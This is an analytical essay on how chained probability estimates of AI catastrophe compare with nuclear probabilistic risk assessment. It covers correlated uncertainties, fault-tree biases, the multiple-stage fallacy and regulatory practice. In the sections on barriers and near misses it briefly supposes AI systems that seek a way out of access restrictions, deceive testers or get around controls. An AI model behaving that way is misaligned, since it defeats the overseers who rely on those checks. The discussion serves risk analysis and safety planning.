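These large ratios depend on the assumed distribution as well as on the uncertainty. Song and Kim compare the lognormal with a gamma distribution, another common choice, that has the same mean and variance. Both give the same ratio for two components, but for three components and an error factor of 10, the gamma gives about 94 and the lognormal gives 360. The difference comes from extreme failure rates, on which analysts have little data.

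### One accident and a whole reactor

Song and Kim apply their formulas to a reactor accident in which high-pressure coolant escapes through a pipe into a low-pressure system outside the containment building. Several valves are meant to block this flow, and analysts estimate the failure rates of identical valves from the same data. Accounting for this shared data raises the calculated frequency of the accident in Korea's standard reactors by a factor of about 300. Some of the valves had an error factor of 50, for which the lognormal formula gives a factor of nearly 300 with just two valves.

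The effect on a whole plant is usually much smaller. *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution* (Choi, 2018) tests a plant model with 24,083 minimal cut sets, of which 3,641 contain components with correlated estimates. Allowing for the correlation raises the calculated core damage frequency from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years, an increase of less than 1%.

*How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) gives two reasons why the effect tends to be small. Core damage has many causes, most of which don't depend on several estimates from the same data. Analysts also collect records from the plant itself, so fewer components rely on shared data. But an analyst who ignores the correlation may discard a cut set because its probability looks negligible, which removes that accident from the model.

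A chained model of AI catastrophe is more like a model of the single accident than of the whole plant. It usually has only one path, so an error in that path carries fully into the total. There are also no operating records from which to estimate each step separately, and many of the estimates rest on the same broad beliefs, such as how hard alignment is or how careful AI companies are.

Ratios in the hundreds cannot occur in most AI chains, however, because the step probabilities are too high. A probability cannot exceed 1, so E[p²] cannot exceed E[p]. If the average is 1%, the true probability for a pair can be up to 100 times the naive estimate, but if the average is 60%, it can be at most 1.7 times. Errors in a longer chain can still be large enough to matter.

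### A chain in two possible worlds

A forecaster is estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe that requires four steps, and thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the dangerous world, alignment is hard and companies are careless, and each step has a probability of 0.9. In the safer world, each step has a probability of 0.3. The steps are independent within each world.

Averaged over the two worlds, every step has a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these averages gives:

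0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13

But the chance of catastrophe is 66% in the dangerous world and just under 1% in the safer one. Because the worlds are equally likely, the right answer is the average of those figures:

(0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴) / 2 = 0.33

The chain rule has not failed, because 0.6 is the right conditional probability only for the first step. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous, so the forecaster should give the next step a higher probability:

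| Step | Chance that the world is dangerous, given the earlier steps | Correct probability of this step | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 33% |

The first step happens in 90% of dangerous worlds and 30% of safer ones, so once it has happened, the odds are three to one that the world is dangerous. The probability of the second step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is 0.75. The same calculation gives the later rows.

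The gap between 13% and 33% is large because the two worlds are so different. If the step probabilities were 0.7 and 0.5, the naive answer would still be 13%, but the right one would be only 15%. A forecaster therefore needs to account for this problem only when deeply unsure how dangerous the world is.

Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities, so his 5% needs no correction if he took into account what the earlier premises imply about the later ones. Multiplying his answer by some factor for correlation could count the same evidence twice. A reader can only check whether each figure is reasonable under the conditions it assumes. His 40% for the fifth premise, for example, assumes a world where alignment has proved hard, developers have deployed dangerous systems anyway, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. People in such a world are probably less competent than they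 are on average, and the 40% should reflect that. People may find it hard to revise their beliefs this far for a situation they are only imagining.

Dependence between steps can also make the naive product too high. For example, damage from misaligned AI might lead governments to act, making permanent disempowerment less likely. Suppose a two-step chain has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 in one world and 0.3 and 0.9 in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each step again averages 0.6, so the naive product is 36%, but the probability of both steps happening is 27%.

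### How Bates reached 1.6%

Bates's essay on uncertainty in AI risk estimates puts the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system at about 1.6%, assuming artificial general intelligence is eventually invented. The figure comes from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, and the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

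Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, a computer picked an answer to each question separately and at random from all the responses, then multiplied the answers. One simulated forecast could therefore combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

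The low forecasts arise because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates also checked that the pattern comes from large disagreements. When the simulation varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to his original estimate.

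The step from these results to 1.6% is much less convincing. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, so very low forecasts have a great deal of influence on it. Bates says the simple average of the simulated forecasts is perhaps around 15%.

If each simulated forecast represents a possible world with its own level of risk, as Bates suggests, the overall chance of catastrophe is the simple average. In the four-step example, half the worlds have a 66% risk and half have a risk just under 1%. Catastrophe happens in 33% of cases, but the geometric mean is only 7%, so an insurer who used it to set prices would lose a lot of money.

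A geometric mean is easier to defend when it combines the opinions of different forecasters. But most of Bates's simulated forecasts mix answers from several people, so they are not anyone's opinion.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, a question it suits better than AI catastrophe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that humans are alone, so the average is a poor guide to what people should expect to see. If a coin toss decides whether AI catastrophe is certain or impossible, the average risk is 50%, which is also the chance of catastrophe.

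Drawing each answer separately also treats the answers as independent. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters." In Bates's example, alignment may be easier if developers build advanced AI by copying human brains, because its values would start out human.

The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers suggest how much this can matter. For the first five premises, averaging the answers of the seven people in the earlier table, including Carlsmith, and multiplying those averages gives 6.7%. Multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the products gives 12.4%, nearly twice as much, because people who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. Seven people are too few to give a reliable ratio, but sampling the answers to each premise independently would lose this pattern.

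Correlation would change the spread of Bates's results too. In the four-step example, drawing the steps separately gives a risk above 50% in only 1 of 16 combinations and a risk below 3% in 5 of 16, when the true chance of each is one in two. Separate draws produce too many middling forecasts and too few extreme ones. But the geometric mean is 7% with or without the correlation, so allowing for correlation in the same survey answers would leave the 1.6% unchanged, even if it greatly raised the average risk.

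Readers of the essay also objected that a long chain tends to give a low answer whatever its subject. The product of six probabilities drawn at random between 10% and 90% averages about 1.6%, which happens to match Bates's result. Bates anticipated a version of this objection and merged some steps, leaving four. This made very low-risk worlds less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. The result therefore does not depend on having exactly six steps, but this test cannot establish that catastrophe requires all of them.

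One of the survey's steps, that AI will *not* be deliberately given a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, is plainly not required for a catastrophe. The average estimate for this step was 62.5%. The chain leaves out the other 37.5% because Bates wanted to estimate only the danger from AI that nobody controls. The 1.6% is therefore not an estimate of the total risk from AI, even if the chain's assumptions are correct.

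The essay is more useful for its advice about research. An average risk of 15% could mean that everyone is fairly sure the risk is about 15%, or that the risk is probably tiny but might be enormous. In the second case, finding out whether it is tiny or enormous would be very valuable, because the answer could justify much stronger or much weaker precautions. Bates finds that the most informative step to investigate is whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower them.

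### Dependence lowers the chance of at least one failure

When failures tend to happen together, it becomes more likely that all of them happen but less likely that at least one does. The probability for an OR gate is the sum of the separate probabilities minus their overlap, so more overlap lowers it. If the two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time share a tenth of their failures, the chance that both fail rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, and the chance that at least one fails falls from 1.99% to 1.89%.

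The difference is larger with more components, as with the ten AI developers who each had a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system. The 40% chance that at least one would do so assumed independence, but developers may use similar training methods and hire people with similar ideas, so they may tend to make the same mistakes:

| Share of each developer's risk that is common to all | At least one dangerous system | All ten developers deploy one |
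|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Half | 24% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If a single dangerous system is enough for catastrophe, similar developers are safer than varied ones with the same individual risk. If other developers' safe systems could help contain a dangerous one, similarity may increase the risk, because there might be no safe systems left. An analyst has to decide which situation the model represents before judging whether correlation raises or lowers the risk.

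The same arithmetic affects the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. Suppose survival requires four things to go right, each with an average probability of 0.6. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 87%. Now suppose each has a probability of 0.9 if humanity is generally competent and 0.3 if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance of catastrophe falls to 67%. Ignoring shared causes therefore makes catastrophe look too likely when an estimate multiplies the conditions for survival, and too unlikely when it multiplies the steps towards disaster.

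Estimating all the correlations directly is rarely practical. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and a model with 10 parameters has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume no such correlations, which is hard to justify. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. But adding correlations to a model adds more uncertain numbers, which can introduce as much doubt as they remove.

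An analyst can often do better by naming the shared cause. A model of ten steps with two possible worlds needs only 21 numbers: one for the odds between the worlds, and ten for the probabilities of the steps in each world. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events depend on one another, extend this to several shared causes. The analyst still has to guess how much the worlds differ, but that is easier to debate than 45 separate correlations.

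If an analyst knows only that each of four steps has an overall probability of 60%, the chance that all four happen could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 13%, but this assumes that the steps are independent, even if the analyst doesn't say so.

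## How dividing a question changes the answers

People estimate the probabilities in a tree or chain, and they answer the same question differently depending on how an analyst divides it. Psychologists measured this effect in the 1970s with a fault tree for a car that won't start.

### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a tree diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures would have causes belonging to each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches.

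*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and results. The psychologists told every group that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". They also repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree 1 | Students, pruned tree 2 | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree 1 |
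|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% | 11% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% | 25% | removed |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | removed | 5% | 7% |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 7% | 2% | removed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| Consistent answer for "all other problems" | | 47% | 61% | | 44% |
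| People in the group | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

Cars can still fail for a reason that has been removed from the diagram, so that branch's share of the probability should move to "all other problems". Students given the first pruned tree should have added 39 percentage points to the original 8, but they added only 6. Those given the second pruned tree added 15 of the 53 points they should have, and the mechanics added about 16 of 38. Most of the probability from the removed branches went to the branches still shown.

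The consistent answers in the table come from what other people said about the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the answers conflict but not which are closest to the truth. The groups of mechanics were also small. But the gaps are large, and a second study with pruned trees gave the same result. That study also found that leaving out causes lowered people's estimates for the top event, a car failing to start.

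Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that splitting one branch into two made people give that cause more weight. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects.

### Why people underrate what isn't listed

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the car result. People may fail to think of causes missing from the tree. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a corroded battery cable, for example, under a branch they can see. Or they may trust the tree's designer to have listed everything important, in which case a low figure for "all other problems" would be reasonable.

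Russo and Kolzow tested these explanations separately by varying the credibility of the fault tree's cover story, asking people to produce causes of failure, and asking people to sort causes into categories. The main problem was that people did not think of the missing causes. Unclear categories made it worse, but trust in the tree's designer explained none of it. Clearer category definitions can therefore help with only part of the problem.

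*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by pruning, but still did not adjust fully. The mechanics showed the same pattern, moving about two-fifths of the missing probability, while the two groups of students moved about a sixth and a quarter.

People's estimates also lean towards giving every listed possibility an equal share. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving each one the same probability and then adjust too little. In a tree with four branches, each would start at 25%. This explanation can't fully account for the car result, because all three groups with pruned trees put "all other problems" below 25%. Someone who started at 25% and adjusted too little towards 47% would have ended above 25%.

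### Listing the parts of an outcome

Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge the longer version more likely.

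In the theory, each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to a person. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A or B usually increases the support for it. Suppose a person sees one unit of support for an AI catastrophe and nine for its absence, and so gives catastrophe a 10% chance. If a list of possible catastrophes doubles the support for catastrophe, the answer rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If a list of ways to keep AI safe instead doubles the support for the absence of catastrophe, the answer falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

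Neither list has to contain anything the person didn't already know. Still, the shorter description isn't necessarily more accurate, because a list can remind people of real dangers they would otherwise have ignored. An estimate is most suspect when the analyst has described one side in detail and the other in a single phrase.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy, which Carlsmith tried to check for, gets its name from a 2016 Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that listing stages and multiplying moderate probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

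His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the same argument, lists Silver's six stages: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies out to about 1.6% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

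The example is weaker than it looks because traders in March knew how convincingly Trump had won the earlier contests, which Silver could not have known in August. Using 75% for the last two stages combined also raises the original forecast only to 4.7%. The forecast was low mostly because of the first four stages, and one surprising result cannot show what their probabilities should have been.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. Two of them, failing to update on the earlier steps and treating optional steps as required, are problems with the structure of the chain or with its conditional probabilities. The third is a habit of choosing probabilities near the middle of the scale. Suppose that every step in a chain deserves 95%, but a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%:

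| Number of steps | Product at 95% each | Product at 80% each | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | 31 |

If the probability of each step is set too low, even by an amount that looks like sensible caution, a likely event will seem unlikely by the tenth step. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because they have learned to distrust answers like 95%. But a long chain may require even higher probabilities. For 24 steps to give a total of 90%, each must have a probability of about 99.6%.

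### Do people avoid extreme probabilities?

There is good evidence that people are often overconfident. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Almost a quarter of their answers had odds above 100 to 1. When they gave odds of exactly 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Other participants, who first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, did better but were still overconfident.

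These were factual questions with two possible answers, and people may be more cautious about a series of future events. Fox and Clemen's result fits Yudkowsky's claim better. A yes-or-no step has two possibilities, so dividing the probability equally gives each one 50%. Someone who believes a step is 95% likely but moves a third of the way towards 50% will say 80%, as in the table.

The same pull toward 50% also raises probabilities that should be low, turning 5% into 20%, so its effects largely cancel in a chain with some steps above 50% and others below. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities had each been pulled a third of the way toward 50%, the correct ones would be 72.5%, 95%, 35%, 72.5% and 35%. Using these and leaving his sixth unchanged would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

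Some AI forecasters are willing to give extreme probabilities. Kokotajlo gave at least 90% to four of Carlsmith's six premises, and Thorstad gave 0.1% to one and 0.5% to another. If hedging distorts AI estimates, the effect is probably largest for people who think catastrophe is likely but hesitate to assign 95% to several premises in a row.

### Replies to the charge

The chain rule always holds, so anyone who accuses an estimate of the "multiple-stage fallacy" needs to say which step has the wrong probability or isn't required. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the name because it lets a critic dismiss a chain without finding a mistake in it.

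Yudkowsky had done something similar with an estimate by the software engineer Jeff Kaufman, calling it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had divided the success of cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, into many steps. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman points out that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one main route to success. He also denies listing steps to reach a low answer. He had wanted cryonics to work, and he chose the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model.

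Kaufman concedes that his first version had a related fault. It had many separate categories for "other" problems, and the small chances of failure he gave each one combined to a total of 75%, which was too high. In a later version he removed most of that probability, along with steps that were very likely to succeed. The students had made the opposite mistake by giving too little probability to a single "other" branch.

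He still defends dividing questions, because it makes people think through what has to happen and helps them avoid over-optimistic plans. He says businesses predict what share of customers will complete a purchase by estimating each stage of the process, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

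These examples show that the method can work when people get feedback. A business can count how many customers reach each stage and correct its estimates, but nobody can do that for the later steps of an AI catastrophe. Kaufman is right, though, that two disputed examples are too few to show whether dividing questions usually helps or hurts.

Yudkowsky recommends against chaining probability estimates at all, but as Carlsmith warned, that would hide how many conditions a claim depends on. People sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, and they can't easily notice the mistake if they never divide the story.

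### The fallacy in reverse

Hedging can also make catastrophe look too likely. Suppose survival requires ten things to go right, and the right probability for each is 95%. The chance of survival is then 60%, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. If a cautious forecaster gives each condition 80% instead, survival falls to 11% and catastrophe rises to 89%. If the ten conditions were steps towards catastrophe, the same change would lower the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 11%.

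Soares lists many things that must go right but doesn't multiply probabilities for them. A reader who did could reach a very high estimate of catastrophe just by being reluctant to call any of them nearly certain.

Long lists of possible routes to catastrophe have the same problem as long chains of steps. If a forecaster never gives any route less than 1%, the combined probability for 100 independent routes is at least 63%, even if the estimate for most of them should be one in a million.

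The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst has laid out the question:

| Layout and judgement | Effect on the estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The model omits some routes, and people put too little under "other" | Too low |
| The model describes many routes to catastrophe but treats safety as one outcome | Tends to rise |
| The model describes many ways to stay safe but treats catastrophe as one outcome | Tends to fall |
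| Catastrophe requires many likely steps, and people rate each too close to 50% | Too low |
| Catastrophe requires unlikely steps, and people rate each too close to 50% | Too high |
| Survival requires many likely conditions, and people rate each too close to 50% | Too high |

Carlsmith's estimate is most vulnerable to the first of these errors. He added one or two percentage points for scenarios outside his premises. If he underestimated them by the same factor as the mechanics did, he should have added about 2.5 to 5 points. If he underestimated them by the same factor as the students who saw the first pruned tree, he should have added about 6 to 13. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because Carlsmith had explicitly considered some missing scenarios, while the students were filling in a form about cars.

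### Checking the answers

One check is to ask the question again with fewer steps. Carlsmith's three-step estimate matched his six-step one, while Soares's was slightly higher than his six-step one, as Yudkowsky would expect. But both men knew both versions, so it would be better to give each version to different people, as the psychologists did in the car study.

Another check is to estimate the probability that the event does not happen. Restating "95% likely to succeed" as "fails 1 time in 20" may help a forecaster decide whether the figure is too cautious. But Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge only an event and its opposite, the two answers tend to add up to 100% anyway. The check is more useful if the forecaster first lists the ways each could happen. If someone says 30% for catastrophe after listing routes to it, and 90% for safety after listing ways to achieve it, the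 total is 120%, so listing the routes has changed at least one answer. Together the answers imply a range of 10% to 30% for catastrophe, and reporting only one end of it hides the disagreement.

Comparing the product of the step probabilities with a direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe can also reveal a conflict. The direct estimate was higher for both Kokotajlo and the people in Bates's survey. Hedging on the individual steps or routes to catastrophe missing from the chain could explain the gap. To tell these apart, a forecaster can directly estimate the chance that every step happens. Missing routes don't affect that estimate, so if it differs from the product, the forecaster's answers are inconsistent.

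A forecaster's record on other questions can reveal hedging. Forecasters are too cautious if events they rate at 80% happen 95% of the time, and overconfident if those events happen 60% of the time. Short-term questions about AI can provide such a record within months, but someone who is well calibrated about next year's models may be badly calibrated about events decades away.

Tversky and Koehler found that listing an event's parts distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability. It may therefore help to ask in how many of 100 similar futures a step would happen. However, people in the car experiment were asked about 100 failures and still made large errors.

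Asking for a range instead of a single number is less promising. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on how many possibilities they saw. Ranges also tend to be too narrow. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time.

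## How engineers guard against what they did not foresee

Careful questioning can make people's estimates more consistent, but it can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of. Nuclear engineers and regulators have worked with this problem since the 1970s. They still use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but they limit what they use its numbers for and add protections that work even when the model is incomplete.

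### Ranking accidents without trusting the total

Lewis and colleagues thought event trees and fault trees were a sound way to study reactor safety, and they wanted the NRC to use them more. But they distrusted the Reactor Safety Study's numbers. The study put the uncertainty in its core melt estimate at a factor of five. They were sure this was too small, but they could not say how large the uncertainty should be, or whether the estimate itself was too high or too low.

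They recommended using the method mainly to map how accidents could unfold and to identify the most important sequences. Analysts could do this even with poor data, as long as they stated the limits of their knowledge and felt no pressure to put numbers on what they could not quantify. Analysts should generally avoid giving absolute probabilities for parts of a plant unless they had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty.

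If every estimate in a risk analysis is five times too low, the total is wrong but the accident sequences are still ranked correctly. The Reactor Safety Study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. Engineers could see that the valve deserved attention without knowing the exact risk. A ranking can still be wrong if some estimates are much further off than others, and it can't include a sequence that is missing from the model.

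In January 1979, about ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC accepted the group's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable. It also withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. When the NRC published the study in 1975, it had announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

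NRC staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. If they compared nuclear power with other risks, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it is to be confident in probabilities far too low for experience to confirm. The NRC still supported using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely.

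A chained model of AI catastrophe gives less help with setting priorities, because it usually has only one path and so offers no comparison between paths. It also provides no ranking of its steps, because halving any one probability halves the product. To set priorities, people also need to know which steps they could make less likely, and how much money and effort that would take.

### Barriers that work whatever the cause

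Engineers had to protect people from reactors long before they could calculate the risk. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history of the Reactor Safety Study, describes how the American government's safety advisers first tried to rely on distance. Soon after the government set up their committee in 1947, they proposed a zone around each reactor where nobody could live, with a radius of:

miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

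Under the advisers' rule, a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts needed a safety zone extending 5 miles. They defended such caution by saying how much they did not know. Distance gives some protection whatever causes an accident, but it can be expensive. The rule proved unworkable even at Hanford, a remote site where reactors made plutonium for American weapons, because some of the zones extended beyond the site's borders.

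The advisers then pressed General Electric, which ran Hanford, for a better solution. In 1953 one of the company's statisticians proposed studying each event in a "chain of events" leading to disaster and combining the results, an early kind of chained estimate. Eight months later the company realised it could not get realistic probabilities. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers knew too little about each other's fields.

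Later designs rely more on safety margins and defence in depth. A safety margin is the gap between the load a part is expected to bear and the load it can bear. Defence in depth means placing several protections between a hazard and the public, so that no single failure can cause a disaster. In a typical power reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and a containment building encloses the vessel.

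Barriers such as a reactor's containment building can reduce risks that nobody has estimated. Suppose analysts expect one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but unforeseen causes make the true rate one in 5,000. If the containment building holds in nine melts out of ten, a large release will still happen only once in 50,000 reactor-years, even though the analysts underestimated the rate of melts. At Three Mile Island the building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, although the Reactor Safety Study had overlooked one of the problems that led to the melt.

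The benefit is smaller if whatever melts the core can also damage the building, and AI safeguards may be especially prone to such shared failures. The closest equivalents to a containment building are restrictions that apply whatever an AI system's objectives are, such as limits on its access to networks, money and other computers. Unlike a molten core, however, a capable AI system might look for a way out. Restrictions also tend to make AI less useful, because an AI agent often needs access to the outside world to do its job, whereas a reactor can supply electricity from inside a sealed building.

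### Learning from near misses

Lewis and colleagues also wanted the NRC to analyse precursors, which are events that go part of the way towards a serious accident. For each one, analysts estimate how likely it was to end in core damage, given what had already failed.

Suppose that over 1,000 reactor-years there are five events in which all but one of the safeguards fail, and the last safeguard has a 1% chance of failing each time. The estimated rate of core damage from such events is:

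5 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 1 in 20,000 reactor-years

The analysts can make this estimate even if no core melt has happened. They count the times the other safeguards failed, so they don't need to have foreseen how those failures would happen. They need a model only for the rest of the path.

People still have to recognise a precursor and act on it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same combination led to the accident at Three Mile Island, whose operators had not learned of the earlier event.

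AI developers could keep similar records of systems that deceive testers or get around controls. Such incidents would show that the early part of a path to catastrophe is possible, even if nobody had predicted it. But the rest of the path would often be long. Nobody can measure how often a system that escapes control would go on to disempower humanity, whereas engineers can test the last working pump many times. The records would also be biased, because overseers may not notice successful deceptions.

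### Dealing with known omissions

The NRC guidance by Drouin and colleagues, known as NUREG-1855, gives a procedure for plant owners who want to use a PRA that they know is incomplete. It applies to particular decisions, such as whether to allow longer repairs while a reactor is running:

1. The owner works out which equipment and hazards the decision could affect, and checks whether the PRA covers them.
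2. The owner tries to rule out each missing item by argument. For example, an avalanche cannot reach a plant in the middle of a desert.
3. If argument is not enough, the owner estimates the item's risk, starting with very pessimistic assumptions. If even this estimate is negligible, the item can stay out of the model. Otherwise the owner can try a more realistic calculation.
4. If the item could still affect the decision, the owner adds it to the PRA or changes the proposal. A plant with no model of fires could, for instance, leave its fire protection equipment out of the proposed change.
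5. If the case is still weak, the owner can add protection or monitoring. Someone who patrols for fires may catch a slow one, but would be no use against a sudden electrical explosion.

NRC staff then expect a stronger justification the closer the calculated risk is to the guideline.

The most pessimistic calculation in the third step is a bounding analysis. It assumes the worst credible outcome and uses an upper limit for its probability. An analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys everything there and that nothing puts the fire out. If the risk is small even then, the analyst does not need to model how fires spread.

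This method can help with some of the paths missing from a chained AI estimate. Suppose a forecaster is confident that the chance of an accidental release not covered by the chain is at most 2%. Even if all such releases led to catastrophe, they would add at most two percentage points to the total. But the method doesn't work for everything outside the chain at once, because nobody can confidently put a low limit on the chance of routes they haven't imagined. Without that limit, the upper bound on the total is 100%.

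Monitoring is useful when nobody can predict the effect of a change. An owner who wants to relax the special rules for some equipment can assume that its failure rate will rise by a certain factor, show that this would add little risk, and then monitor the equipment to check that the actual rise is no larger. This requires enough failures to count. An AI developer could do the same with small, frequent errors, such as a monitor missing harmful actions that testers have planted, but not with catastrophes, because it could not wait for several to happen.

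### Risk figures in licensing today

Countries differ in how much they rely on the totals. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, report a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. Some countries set limits on the calculated frequency of core damage, while others set objectives or no figure at all:

| Country | Criterion for core damage, per reactor-year |
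|---|---|
| United States | Objective of 1 in 10,000 |
| Switzerland | Limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, with an objective of 1 in 100,000 |
| Hungary | Limit of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000, as an objective for existing plants and a limit for new ones |
| Netherlands | Limit of 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Belgium, Germany and Spain | No figure set by the regulator |

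A limit depends on the absolute probabilities that Lewis and colleagues distrusted. It also gives plants a reason to omit hazards, since leaving out earthquakes lowers the reported risk. Some regulators reduce this problem by specifying what the PRA must cover. The French limit for new plants, for example, applies to technical failures, human errors and every hazard except malicious acts. Even so, no regulator can check a figure of 1 in 1,000,000 against experience, because the world's commercial reactors had run for only about 15,000 reactor-years by 2012.

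American regulators have begun to give PRA a larger role. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that PRA largely complements other requirements under the older licensing rules, but is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies and security under the new Part 53 rules. Applicants under Part 53 also propose their own risk measures and targets. The new rules are optional and took effect in April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. More changes may follow. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July.

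Part 53 is meant for advanced reactors, and a PRA is most likely to miss something when a design is new. Applicants are expected to consider novel fuels and coolants and the effects of several reactors on one site. That should reduce the known omissions, but engineers may need operating experience to find the others. Demonstration reactors can provide some of that experience, and a separate NRC rule from 2026 lets applicants for commercial licences draw on the government's earlier authorisation of those reactors. No comparable small-scale demonstration can show that humanity would survive losing control of advanced AI.

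### A term for unknown causes

Unlike these measures, NASA's table of margins adjusts the model's estimate for failures that nobody has identified, by multiplying the whole estimate. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding a residual term, "unknown failure causes", to the fault tree itself. The term goes under an OR gate beside the known causes, both at the top of the tree and at each lower level where analysts have divided an event into its causes.

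If known and unknown causes are independent, the usual rule for an OR gate gives:

total = known + unknown − known × unknown

An analyst who has a figure for the total and another for the known causes can rearrange this:

unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

If a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives a 10% chance of failure but experience with similar systems suggests 30%, the chance of failure from unknown causes is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%.

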